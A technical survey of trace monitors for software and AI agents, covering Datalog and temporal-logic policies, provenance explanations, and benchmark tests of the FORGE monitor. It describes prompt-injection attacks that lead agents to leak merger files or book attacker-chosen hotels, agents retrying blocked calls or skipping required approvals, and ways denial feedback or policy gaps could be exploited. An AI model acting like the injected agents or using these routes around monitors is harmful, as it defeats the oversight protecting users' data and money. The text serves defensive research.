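Programmers checked runs of ordinary software against declarative rules long before anyone did so for agents. A busy Java program produces far more events than an agent, so it was rarely practical for these monitors to keep a complete trace, and they differ mainly in what they keep instead.

### Queries compiled into the program

Goldsmith, O'Callahan and Aiken (2005), in *Relational Queries Over Program Traces*, introduced PTQL, an SQL-like language that treats a run of a Java program as two relations. One has a row for each method call, with its thread, arguments, result, start time and end time. The other has a row for each object the program creates. To find out whether a database transaction ever leads to a call to `sleep`, a programmer joins the first relation with itself. In Datalog, the query would be:

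```
sleeps_inside(D, S) :- method(D, do_transaction, T, B1, E1),
                       method(S, sleep, T, B2, E2), B1 < B2, E2 < E1.
```

T is the thread, and the B and E variables are start and end times. PTQL expresses `not` with an antijoin, but it has no recursion.

As *Light-Weight Instrumentation from Relational Queries Over Program Traces* (O'Callahan, 2005) explains, the compiler translates the query into extra code inside the program and never builds the database of calls. For this query, the extra code only keeps a list of transactions in progress. When `sleep` starts, the code checks the list for a transaction on the same thread. It doesn't have to wait for either method to end, because a call that starts inside another on the same thread also ends inside it. In tests on 11 Java programs, most queries added little running time, but in the worst case the program took 17.6 times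 as long.

*Finding Application Errors and Security Flaws Using PQL*, by Martin, Livshits and Lam, presented a similar language at the same conference. A PQL query resembles a short piece of the forbidden code, and it can call itself, so it can follow data through any number of steps. PQL can also repair the errors it finds. If text from a web request reaches a database command, PQL can replace the command with one that checks the text first, and if a method opens a file and returns without closing it, PQL can insert the missing call. FORGE, by contrast, blocks the action and leaves the repair to the agent. Martin and colleagues found 206 errors in six large applications, with slowdowns of 9 to 125%.

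PQL builds partial matches as events arrive, while PTQL stores the events and joins them once a match could be complete. If a query joins three kinds of event and the run has 1,000 of each, PQL could in the worst case hold a billion partial matches, while PTQL would store 3,000 events. PQL works well when few events can be combined into partial matches, which is probably typical of agent policies too.

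### Rules that rewrite a small memory

*Rule-Based Runtime Verification* (Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, 2004) describes Eagle, which checks each event without storing the trace. Eagle keeps a formula that describes what the rest of the run must satisfy, and rewrites it at every event. Suppose every payment must eventually get a receipt. After a payment of invoice 7, the formula becomes "a receipt for invoice 7 must follow, and the original rule still applies". The receipt removes the first part. With hundreds of payments awaiting receipts, the formula gets long. *Rule systems for run-time monitoring* (Barringer, Rydeheard and Havelund, 2007) reports that manipulating large formulas had made Eagle inefficient in practice.

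They replaced it with RuleR, whose memory is a set of facts. RuleR is simpler to implement, and a compiler can translate many temporal logics into its rules. A RuleR-style version of the leak policy, in simplified notation, is:

```
always Start:       reads_untrusted(F)  ->  Tainted(F)
state Tainted(F):   reads_protected(G)  ->  Armed(F, G)
state Armed(F, G):  emails_outside(A)   ->  Violation(A, F, G)
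```

The name before each colon is a fact. While it is in memory, its rule waits for the event to the left of the arrow, then adds the fact on the right. An `always` fact stays in memory permanently, while a `state` fact disappears when its rule fires. On the running example, the memory changes as follows:

| Event | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|
| e0: system message | `Start` |
| e1: user's request | `Start` |
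| e2: call to read the vendor document | `Start` |
| e3: vendor document | `Start`, `Tainted(vendor.txt)` |
| e4: call to read the internal file | `Start`, `Tainted(vendor.txt)` |
| e5: internal file | `Start`, `Armed(vendor.txt, merger.txt)` |
| e6: email to an outsider | `Start`, `Violation(audit@xyz.example, vendor.txt, merger.txt)` |

The monitor never holds more than two facts, but its rules can easily discard a fact that is needed later. `Armed` disappears at e6, so the monitor would miss a second email unless the last rule also restored `Armed`. The rules also miss the leak if the agent reads the internal file first, because no `Tainted` fact exists yet. The Datalog policy catches both cases. Storing taint and secrets as separate permanent facts, and testing for both when the agent sends an email, would fix the rules.

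Klaus Havelund's LogFire, published in 2015, is a library for writing such rules in Scala. It uses Rete, an algorithm from the expert systems of the 1970s that stores partial matches, so a new fact triggers only the rules it could complete. This avoids the same repeated work as semi-naive evaluation. Unlike Datalog rules, LogFire's rules can delete facts, so the result can depend on the order in which they fire.

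### One policy in two languages

With temporal logic, the author doesn't have to decide what to remember. Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, describes a trace as a sequence of small databases D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, with time stamps τ₀ ≤ τ₁ ≤ τ₂. Each database holds the facts that arrive at one moment. The main operator for the past is `SINCE`. The formula `α SINCE[a,b] β` is true at position i if there is a position j ≤ i such that

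a ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ b, β is true at j, and α is true at every k with j < k ≤ i.

`ONCE[a,b] β` is the special case in which α is always true. Without an interval, any distance in time will do.

Take the policy that an agent may not perform an irreversible action on an object without earlier approval of that object. In Datalog it needs two rules:

```
cleared(E, O)   :- irreversible(E, O), event(E, S, P),
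                   approval(X, O),     event(X, S, Q), Q < P.
violation(E, O) :- irreversible(E, O), not cleared(E, O).
```

O appears in both heads because one call may delete several files, and approval for one shouldn't clear the others. In MFOTL, with s for the session, the policy is

□ ∀s, o. irreversible(s, o) → ◆ approval(s, o),

where □ means "at every position" and ◆ means `ONCE`. A monitor looks for violations, so the author gives it the negated form:

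```
irreversible(s, o) AND NOT ONCE approval(s, o)
```

`ONCE` already encodes the order of events, so the formula needs no positions or event identifiers. But `ONCE` includes the current moment, so if an encoder puts an approval and a deletion into the same database, the approval satisfies the formula but not the Datalog rules. Writing `PREVIOUS ONCE` instead removes the difference.

### Windows and memory, chains and delegation

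To make approvals expire after a day, an author changes `ONCE` to `ONCE[0,24]`, with hours as the unit. To account for withdrawn approvals, the author changes the condition to `(NOT revoked(s, o)) SINCE approval(s, o)`. In plain Datalog, the first change requires time stamps and subtraction, and the second requires an extra rule that searches for a withdrawal between two events.

The formula also determines what the monitor can discard. For `ONCE[0,24] approval(s, o)`, the monitor needs only the latest approval of each object, which it can drop after 24 hours. Without the window, it keeps one row for each approved object and discards all other events. A Datalog engine needs a separate analysis to determine which facts no later rule can use.

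MFOTL can also refer to the future within a time limit, as in "a receipt must follow within an hour". The monitor then delays its verdict until the hour has passed.

Two Datalog rules can track taint through a chain of agents of any length, but Zingg, Krstić and colleagues conjecture in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* that MFOTL without recursion can't express such a chain. Chains of delegation pose the same problem.

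### MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon

MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL, dates from 2011. It stores finite tables, so it has a restriction similar to Datalog's safety condition. `NOT approval(s, o)` alone has infinitely many answers, but `irreversible(s, o) AND NOT ONCE approval(s, o)` has finitely many, because the first condition limits s and o.

DejaVu avoids this restriction by storing relations as binary decision diagrams, the structure that bddbddb uses for program analysis. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) notes that these diagrams can represent infinite relations. But DejaVu accepts only past-time formulas without free variables. It can report that an unapproved deletion happened at a given event, while MonPoly also lists the sessions and objects involved.

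VeriMon addresses the risk that the monitor is wrong. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved VeriMon's algorithm correct with the proof assistant Isabelle and generated a program from the proof. They then compared its output with that of other monitors and found discrepancies. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later added aggregates, regular expressions and faster joins, again with proofs. The proofs don't cover the parser that reads the policy.

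### Recursion, one event at a time

Zingg and colleagues added recursion to VeriMon in 2022. DejaVu already had recursive rules, but without time windows or references to the future. In VeriMon, a definition can refer to itself as long as it refers only to strictly earlier moments. A taint policy could be:

```
LETPAST tainted(y) =
       untrusted(y)
    OR (PREVIOUS tainted(y))
    OR (EXISTS x. (PREVIOUS tainted(x)) AND edge(x, y))
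IN emails_outside(y) AND tainted(y)
```

The second alternative carries old taint forward, and the third passes it along new edges. In the running example, e3, e4, e5 and e6 become tainted in turn as each arrives. Each event needs a single pass instead of several rounds because edges in a trace lead only forward in time.

Because these monitors look only at the past, they can also use negation safely without levels. The rule "Allow a payment unless an earlier payment of the same invoice was allowed" has one clear meaning, unlike the Datalog rule that allowed two payments to exclude each other. Arithmetic is also safe because a monitor's rule can add one to a number only once per event, whereas a Datalog rule that keeps adding one never finishes.

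Chains whose links arrive out of order are still awkward to handle. Zingg and colleagues use a policy that a process may send data only to its ancestors. The recursive definition of ancestry needs three alternatives if the records of which process started which arrive in order, but five if they can arrive in any order, because a new link may then extend a chain at either end or join two chains. Even then, each link must arrive at a separate moment. If a service loaded all the signed statements about Maria's assistant and its helper at once, a similar definition could miss the helper's right to pay, which Datalog rules would find regardless of order.

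Speed depends on the recursion. On a policy that only depends on whether something has happened before, VeriMon processed 4,000 events in 0.1 seconds and DejaVu took 40.5 seconds. On the process policy, 800 events took VeriMon 64.8 seconds and DejaVu 8.2 seconds, and neither finished 4,000 events within two minutes. VeriMon goes through the whole recursive relation at each event, and its joins don't yet use indexes. Its average of 81 milliseconds per event would be tolerable for an agent that waits a second for each model reply, but the time per event grows as the session gets longer.

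### MonPoly on agent logs

Kekatos and colleagues chose MonPoly to check recorded agent runs. Their policies compare arbitrary strings, such as payees, and some have time limits. MFOTL handles both. One formula, for example, fires the third time an agent operates the same device within six hours. They also wanted to run an existing monitor unmodified, so that the results wouldn't depend on a checker they had written themselves.

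DejaVu needs an extension to handle time windows. TeSSLa and RTLola, which compute values over streams of data, handle numbers well but are weaker at joins on arbitrary strings. VeriMon covers the same policies as MonPoly and is recommended where a deployment requires a monitor proven correct.

As a check, they ran an untimed approval policy through MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and a program of their own, and all four flagged the same 347 attacks. This is good evidence that the monitors evaluated the formula correctly. But all four used the same encoded events, so the comparison couldn't reveal whether the encoder had mislabeled a tool. The formula also matched approvals to a whole run instead of an object, so approving one deletion would have cleared any other deletion in that run.

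An earlier system, Maris (2025), ran MonPoly inside the agent software to enforce privacy policies. Its developers tested it on three applications with 20 synthetic queries each.

### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (July 2026) introduced a temporal language for tool calls. Its trace is a list of calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. Built-in conditions check, for instance, whether the agent called a tool with certain arguments, how often it did so, or whether one tool's first call came before another's. Users can combine these conditions with operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually", and can repeat a condition for every value in a list taken from the trace.

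`G(search → F cite)` should mean that a citation follows every search. But according to the paper's appendix, the evaluator checks built-in conditions against the whole trace, regardless of the current position. If that description is literally correct, an agent could cite first, search afterwards, and still pass. A custom condition that uses the position would avoid the problem.

The same constraints have three uses. The first is scoring. Each constraint has a weight, and the score is

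C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints).

An agent that breaks one of twenty equally weighted constraints scores 0.95, even if that constraint prohibited an irreversible payment. The score is therefore better for comparing agents than for deciding whether a run was safe.

To enforce constraints, the AgentLTL monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and checks the constraints that a partial run can definitively violate. Elkoussy and Perez, who developed AgentLTL, tested seven models on synthetic procedures with 2 to 50 required calls. In a lenient setting, the monitor blocked a bad call with a warning but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. This raised the average score of five models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867. In a stricter setting, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same constraint, and three models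 scored lower than they did with the lenient monitor or no monitor. The lenient setting may help an agent that has lost its place in a procedure, but it wouldn't stop one that is following a planted instruction and repeats the blocked call.

Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as half of the reward when training a small model, Qwen3-4B. The other half rewarded correct answers and similarity to a reference run. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and the average compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, so the improvement extended beyond the procedures used in training. Because the reward combined three terms, these gains can't be credited to the compliance score alone.

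## Explaining why a rule fired

A refusal or a compliance score does not provide enough information to fix a problem. When the monitor blocks a harmless email, a developer must find out whether the fault is in the policy, a list of untrusted files or the encoder. An auditor may need to determine months later whether a block was justified. The agent needs much less information, mainly what it may do instead.

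Engines that evaluate rules in rounds keep the facts they derive but not how they derived them. *Debugging Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2020) explains that someone debugging a large set of rules can therefore see a surprising row in a finished table but can't tell where it came from.

### The derivation tree of the blocked email

A derivation tree supplies the missing information. With the edges of the running example as a simple chain, the tree for the verdict on e6 is:

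```
violation(e6)
    call(e6, send_email)
    recipient(e6, outside_address)
    external(outside_address)
    tainted(e6)
        edge(e5, e6)
        tainted(e5)
            edge(e4, e5)
            tainted(e4)
                edge(e3, e4)
                tainted(e3)
                    untrusted(e3)
    has_secret(e6)
        edge(e5, e6)
        has_secret(e5)
            sensitive(e5)
```

The tree shows each derived fact above the facts that matched the body of its rule, and every branch ends in a stored fact. It uses eight of the run's eighteen stored facts. The user's request, e1, isn't among them, so a developer can tell that the policy never checked whether the user had asked for the email.

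### Reasons as sets of facts

The stored facts at the leaves of a derivation tree often matter more than the rules and intermediate steps. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) defines the why-provenance of a verdict as the sets of leaf facts from all its possible derivation trees, with duplicate sets removed. Each set is enough to derive the verdict, and some derivation uses every fact in it.

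On the chain, the why-provenance of `violation(e6)` contains a single set of eight facts. On FORGE's denser graph it contains three sets, because taint can travel from e3 to e6 directly, through e4, or through e4 and e5. These sets differ only in their edges, so a developer would probably see them as one reason.

### One polynomial, several questions

Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced a more general record in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They label each stored fact with a variable. The engine multiplies the labels of facts that a rule uses together, and adds the results when a fact has several derivations.

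Suppose the internal file also came from an untrusted source, so that the email has two independent reasons for its taint. Let u stand for `untrusted(e3)`, v for `untrusted(e5)` and s for `sensitive(e5)`. All other stored facts get the label 1, which means that we take them for granted. On the denser graph, the labels are:

| Fact | Label |
|---|---|
| `tainted(e3)` | u |
| `tainted(e4)` | u |
| `tainted(e5)` | u + v |
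| `tainted(e6)` | u + u + (u + v) = 3u + v |
| `has_secret(e6)` | s |
| `violation(e6)` | (3u + v)s = 3us + vs |

The verdict has two reasons, us and vs. The coefficient 3 counts the three paths from the vendor document to the email.

A semiring is any set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual laws of arithmetic, though subtraction and division may be missing. Replacing the variables with values from different semirings answers different questions about the same polynomial:

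| Question | Multiplication | Addition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the minimal reasons? | merge the sets | pool the sets and drop any that contains another | {u, s} and {v, s} |
| How many derivations are there, with u = v = s = 1? | product | sum | 4 |
| How well supported is the verdict, with u = 3, v = 1 and s = 3? | lower value | higher value | 3 |
| Does the block remain if u is false? | and | or | yes |

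In the third row, 3 could mean that a person labeled the file, and 1 could mean that a classifier predicted its label. If the security team clears the vendor document, u becomes 0 and the answer falls to 1, so the block would depend on the classifier alone.

This doesn't work for probabilities, because the derivations share facts and their probabilities can't simply be added. With u and v at 0.5 and s at 1, the polynomial gives 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use optimization instead.

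### Infinitely many trees

Recursion can make the polynomial infinite. In the delegation example, Maria authorizes the assistant, and the assistant also signs a statement authorizing itself. Let m stand for Maria's statement, a for the assistant's, and p for the derived fact that Maria authorizes the assistant. Then p = m + ap, and substituting p into its own definition repeatedly gives

p = m + am + a²m + a³m + ...

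Each successive term is a derivation that goes around the loop once more. There are infinitely many derivation trees, but the why-provenance has only two members, {m} and {m, a}. The second is a poor explanation because the assistant's signature contributes nothing. Calautti and colleagues therefore propose unambiguous trees, in which every occurrence of a fact must have the same derivation. This requirement excludes the tree for {m, a} because it derives p in two different ways.

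Even without loops, the number of trees can grow exponentially. On FORGE's graph, when a single conversation alternates calls and outputs, each call has three times as many derivations of taint as the previous one. The call at e6 has three, the call at e8 has nine, and the call at e44 has about 3.5 billion, all of which start from the same vendor document.

Calautti and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of facts is a reason is NP-complete in data complexity, even if each rule uses at most one derived relation, as in the taint rules. It's easy to check that a set is sufficient by running the rules on that set alone, but it's hard to decide whether one derivation uses every fact in it. Without recursion, the problem is in AC⁰, as is evaluating the rules. Their tests with an off-the-shelf solver for logical formulas gave encouraging results despite the worst-case complexity.

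Most readers need only one good reason why a rule fired, so a monitor can usually report just one. For rules without negation, the engine can find it by removing stored facts one at a time and putting back any fact whose removal makes the verdict disappear. The remaining facts form a minimal reason, and finding them takes one evaluation per stored fact.

### Soufflé's short trees

Zhao, Subotić and Scholz built a faster method into the Soufflé engine. For each derived fact, the engine stores the number of the rule that produced it and the height of its shortest derivation tree. Input facts have height 0, and a derived fact's height is one more than that of the highest fact used to derive it. If the engine later finds a shorter derivation, it overwrites both numbers.

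To explain a fact, the engine looks up the rule that derived it and searches for facts that match the rule's body and have lower heights. On FORGE's graph, with only the vendor document untrusted, `tainted(e6)` has height 2. Among the tainted events before it, only e3 has a lower height, so the explanation goes directly from the vendor document to the email. Because heights fall at every step, no fact can appear in its own explanation. The engine builds each level of the explanation only when someone asks for it.

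In tests on the Java analysis Doop, this feature made evaluation take 1.31 times as long on average and use 1.76 times as much memory. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that rebuilding a tree took less than a millisecond per node on average. It also reports that storing each fact's direct premises instead took up to 100 times as much memory on a small reachability problem.

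If the same ratio held for FORGE's median decision of 0.19 milliseconds, storing heights would add about 0.06 milliseconds. Agent policies also produce much smaller trees than Doop, whose shortest trees can be more than 200 levels high. A leak through ten handovers between agents would have a tree of height 23, which an auditor could read in full.

The shortest tree is not necessarily an account of what happened, because its edges record only possible influence.

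*Interactive Debugging of Datalog Programs* (Pacak and Erdweg, 2023) offers developers an alternative to trees. Its debugger starts from a question and steps through the rules that could answer it, so the developer can inspect each intermediate state.

### When the cause is something missing

When the rule `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)` fires, one branch of the derivation tree contains the protected call and the other contains only the statement that no approval could be derived. To explain the second branch, the engine has to show why every attempt to derive an approval failed.

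Soufflé leaves part of this work to the user, who picks a rule that could have produced the missing fact and fills in its variables. The engine then marks which conditions hold. Suppose an auditor asks why `approved(e6)` is missing from the longer trace, in which the user approves the email only after the agent has sent it:

| Event chosen as the approval | Does it approve e6? | Does it come before e6? |
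|---|---|---|
| e1: the user's original request | no | yes |
| e8: the user's later message | yes | no |

The row for e8 is the useful one because it shows that an approval exists but came too late. An automatic method would have trouble choosing it, because each row has exactly one failed condition. A trace of 10,000 events produces 10,000 such attempts, and recursive rules can have infinitely many. Zhao and colleagues rely on the user's knowledge for this reason. Even a well-chosen attempt doesn't show whether nobody gave an approval or the encoder failed to recognize one.

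Database researchers call these "why-not" questions. Another way to answer them is to search for the smallest change to the facts that would reverse the verdict. When the approval is missing, that change would be adding one before e6. In practice, the agent has to get approval and propose the email again.

For the leak, the polynomial 3us + vs is zero if s is zero or if both u and v are zero. The agent can't legitimately change any of these, so it must either choose another recipient or not send the email. But an automatic search would also find that adding the attacker's address to the company's own list lifts the block, so the policy author must specify which facts an agent may change.

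A denial by default is even harder to explain. If FORGE blocks an action because no allow rule matched, there is no `Deny` fact and therefore no derivation, so a full explanation would have to cover why each allow rule failed.

### What agent systems return

Invariant's rules don't build on one another, so the events a rule matches are nearly the whole explanation of why it fired. In an example from Invariant's 2024 guide, an agent reads an inbox and then emails an attacker. The reported error contains the rule's message and the offending email, but not the inbox call that made the email a violation. Attaching that call to the error would fix this. A custom error type also lets the surrounding program respond appropriately, for instance by removing documents the user isn't allowed to see. Invariant Labs' example for the later release prints only the rule's message.

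FORGE's algorithm returns a "denial trace" when it derives `Deny`, but Palumbo and colleagues don't specify the trace's format. Their example messages to agents are written in advance. The message for the leak says that the action "would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input" and tells the agent not to email external addresses. It doesn't identify the vendor document or the internal file.

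According to SASY's *How Enforcement Works*, the explanation comes from the policy itself, where rules include a denial message and a suggestion. The agent receives these as lists of reasons and suggestions. In one example, an agent tries to cancel a reservation without looking it up. It receives a denial with an instruction to look up the details first, and its next attempt succeeds. The software also keeps a record of calls, decisions and results that auditors can query afterwards.

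Suggestions work best when the missing step is specific. In Palumbo and colleagues' coding example, an agent tried to publish a search feature without a security scan. The denial named the scanner to run, and the scan found that the new code let users inject database commands. The agent fixed the code, repeated the scan and published. But a written suggestion can become outdated. If an administrator changes a rule to require two approvals but leaves the old message, an agent that follows it will be blocked again.

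### How much to tell the agent

An agent following planted instructions gets the same feedback as one that made an honest mistake. How much this helps an attacker depends on the kind of rule. Solko-Breslin and colleagues already assume that an attacker knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates. If a rule depends only on recorded events, such as whether the agent has read a protected file, explaining the rule doesn't make it easier to break.

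Palumbo and colleagues' injection tests are consistent with this. Under two of their policies, the agent tried to email the attacker 15 times in ten attacked runs, and FORGE blocked every attempt. But the planted text was fixed in advance, so the tests don't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the denials.

Feedback is riskier when a classifier makes the decision, because the agent can reword its text and try again. OpenClaw's privacy check reduces this risk by giving the model only its rejected answer and the reason on the second attempt. Without the private documents it had retrieved, the model can remove details but has no source for new ones. Limiting the number of attempts would also help, as would leaving the classifier's score out of the message, because the agent could use the score to judge how close each rewording came to passing.

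A full derivation tree can also disclose information. The tree for e6 could reveal to anyone who can read the agent's replies that a confidential merger file exists. Quoting the vendor document in the denial would put the planted instruction back into the model's input. It is safer to send the agent a short reason and a permitted next step, and keep the tree in a log that only developers and auditors can read.

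## What tests of trace monitors on agents have found

Most published results for Datalog policies on running agents come from FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues first released as PCAS in February 2026. An October 2026 version of their paper reports four sets of tests. Other researchers have replayed stored runs without an agent or tested much simpler checks.

### From a tool call to a verdict

FORGE leaves the agent's reasoning loop alone. It wraps the functions through which three agent frameworks run tools, along with two Python libraries that send web requests. When the agent's program calls one of these functions, the wrapper holds the call back and the monitor does the following:

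1. Find the message that led to the call.
2. Wait until the monitor's copy of the dependency graph contains that message's whole history.
3. Collect facts about the action, the caller's identity and the history.
4. Evaluate the policy on these facts.
5. If the engine derives `Deny`, block the call. Otherwise, run it if the engine derives `Allow`, and apply the deployment's default if it derives neither.

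Step 1 takes care because the code that makes a web request may be deep inside a tool and have no reference to the model's message. FORGE therefore attaches the message's identifier to the tool call or to the context in which the code runs. For web requests, the monitor can also add a password or key on the server's side, so the agent doesn't have to hold it.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it, as long as two assumptions hold. The monitor must intercept every action the policy covers before the action takes effect (complete mediation), and the facts must accurately describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities that the policy uses (faithful observation).

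In sasylabs' *Securing AI agents*, FORGE's developers explain why they keep the language model out of these assumptions. Suppose a company forbids refunds above $100 without a manager's approval. If the rule is only in the prompt, the model reads it alongside customers' messages, and one that falsely claims an administrator's authority can affect whether the model applies the rule. With a separate monitor, the developers have to establish only that every action reaches the monitor and that the monitor decides according to the policy. They can verify each separately, even if an attacker controls everything the model does.

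Neither check establishes that the policy is good, so tests are mainly useful for finding out whether particular policies stop attacks and how much legitimate work they allow.

### Secret files and an outside address

The smallest test used a GPT-4.1-mini agent with access to email and to files at four levels of secrecy. In the attack, a document contained a fake system update with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. In a harmless task, the agent had to email a summary of a quarterly report to a colleague.

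When the only safeguard was a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the merger plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three configurations and completed the harmless task every time.

| Configuration | Blocked in the five attacked trials |
|---|---|
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for top secret | 9 emails |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for secret | 9 attempts to list files, 2 emails |
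| Taint rule | 6 emails |

The clearance rules come from a 1973 military security model. An agent may not read files above its own clearance, or write to anyone with a lower clearance. These rules need only the proposed call, the agent's identity and lists of clearances. Only the taint rule, which is the leak policy from the running example, queries the trace. Two of the three configurations are therefore evidence for checking calls outside the model, but not for querying the trace. The taint rule is more flexible than the clearance rules, under which an agent cleared for top secret can't send even a lunch invitation to a colleague with a lower clearance.

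Five trials without a leak would be weak evidence for a defense whose verdicts vary randomly, since a true leak rate of up to 45% would be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The small number of trials matters less for FORGE because its rules always give the same verdict on the same facts. But all the trials used the same attack, and testing different attacks would be more informative than repeating this one.

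### Customer service with and without FORGE

A much larger test used the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, which gives the agent a long written policy to follow. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each with three models. Both groups of agents had the written policy in their prompts, and one group also had a Datalog version enforced by FORGE. That made 1,968 trials with FORGE and as many without. The table shows the share of trials that completed the task:

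| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE, completing three fewer airline trials out of 200 and one fewer retail trial out of 456. FORGE blocked Gemini on only two of the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini improved on those two. Its losses came on tasks where FORGE never intervened, so they are probably due to random variation.

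The overall gain came from the tasks where FORGE blocked something. On the airline tasks, 33 combinations of task and model had at least one blocked call, and their success rate rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. On the other 117 combinations, the rate was 84.8% with and without FORGE. The most common reason for a block was that the agent had skipped a required lookup, login or confirmation. Other reasons included canceling an ineligible booking and adding bags that the customer hadn't asked for.

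The first version of the paper reported a much larger improvement in compliance, from 48% to 93%. That version used six tasks, each chosen because it tended to provoke a particular violation, and the percentages match the share of trials that passed. The full benchmark's results are a better guide to what a company could expect.

τ²-Bench mostly scores the final state of the database, so an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still got full marks.

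FORGE's rules also omitted parts of the written policy. Both companies' policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog versions don't include this rule, and agents running under FORGE often broke it. The airline rules accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, so a "yes" about one reservation could authorize a change to another.

### Forty unapproved queries

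In 15 trials, the drug-safety system's agents answered three questions, such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. Without FORGE, they made 40 queries to the US drug regulator's database that lacked the required approval. With FORGE, they attempted 40 such queries, and none succeeded.

All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, so the blocks did no harm on these questions, though harder questions might have revealed some harm. The test shows that FORGE can enforce a procedure across several agents, but because the database is public, it doesn't show that FORGE prevented a serious loss.

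### Two policies for the same attacks

The AgentDojo benchmark, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, can be used to compare policies. Palumbo and colleagues ran the full benchmark five times for each defense, using a GPT-4o model from August 2024 and one standard type of attack. A simple defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool outputs reduced the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%. They then added one of two FORGE policies to this defense.

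The first policy comes from an earlier system called FIDES and judges the agent's context as a whole. Once the agent has read untrusted text, it may not do anything consequential. The policy also restricts where confidential data can go. The second policy, which Palumbo and colleagues designed, checks where the arguments of each call came from. The main rule of each, in simplified form, is:

```
% policy based on the context
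deny(A) :- candidate(A), consequential(A), tainted(A).

% policy based on the arguments
deny(A) :- candidate(A), sends_data(A), tainted(A),
           destination(A, V), not anchored(V).
```

A value is anchored if it comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request or a list the company maintains. Suppose a user asks the agent to read some hotel reviews and send a summary to `anna@example.com`. The context policy blocks the email because the reviews are untrusted, but the argument policy allows it because the user supplied the address.

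| Added to the repeated request | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Context policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| Argument policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

The two policies stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the argument policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many harmless tasks. The argument policy still refused at least one call in 151 of 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those. The context policy refused calls in 287 runs, and the agent completed the task in 10 of them. The test covered only part of FIDES, which also hides some tool results from the model and reveals them selectively.

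The argument policy increased the median runtime by about 6% but the mean by about 30%. Some runs took much longer, probably because the agent kept trying after a refusal. The mean is the more useful figure for a company that pays for every model call.

Much of the argument policy deals with requests that don't name their target. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name appears only in a tool's output, next to names that an attacker could have planted. The policy works out the largest file from the listing and requires the agent's choice to match. Under the basic version of this rule, the agent could delete the largest file, list the files again, and then delete the next largest. A second rule prevents this by denying a deletion if any listing in the agent's history shows a different file as the largest.

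AgentDojo's attack rate also overstates what attackers achieved. Under the argument policy, AgentDojo counted 43 of 4,745 attacked runs as successful attacks. In 33 of them, it counted a Slack attack as successful because the agent had attempted certain calls, although FORGE blocked all of those calls. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE couldn't block because it involved no tool call.

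Without the repeated request, the argument policy also let through three hotel bookings. The attacker asked for the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates of the user's trip. The hotel was in a trusted catalog and the user had asked for a booking, but the policy didn't check the user's price limit.

### Replaying attacks without an agent

In their October 2026 study, Kekatos and colleagues checked AgentDojo runs that the benchmark's developers had already recorded, rather than running an agent themselves. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one kind of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. They also tried the rules on the STAC attacks and on R-Judge, a set of agent records that people had labeled safe or unsafe.

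| Records | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | none in the set |
| AgentDojo, runs by GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The AgentDojo figures cover only attacks that succeeded. Because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, the rules flagged every action of a risky kind. In the banking runs, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules like these could help choose runs for human review but shouldn't block actions. The rate on R-Judge is low because many of its unsafe records contain bad advice or private information in ordinary text, which a rule about types of action can't detect.

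More specific rules did better. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the payee hasn't appeared in earlier account records. For office work, they flagged an email only if the recipient hadn't appeared in a directory field:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
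| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any message or export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
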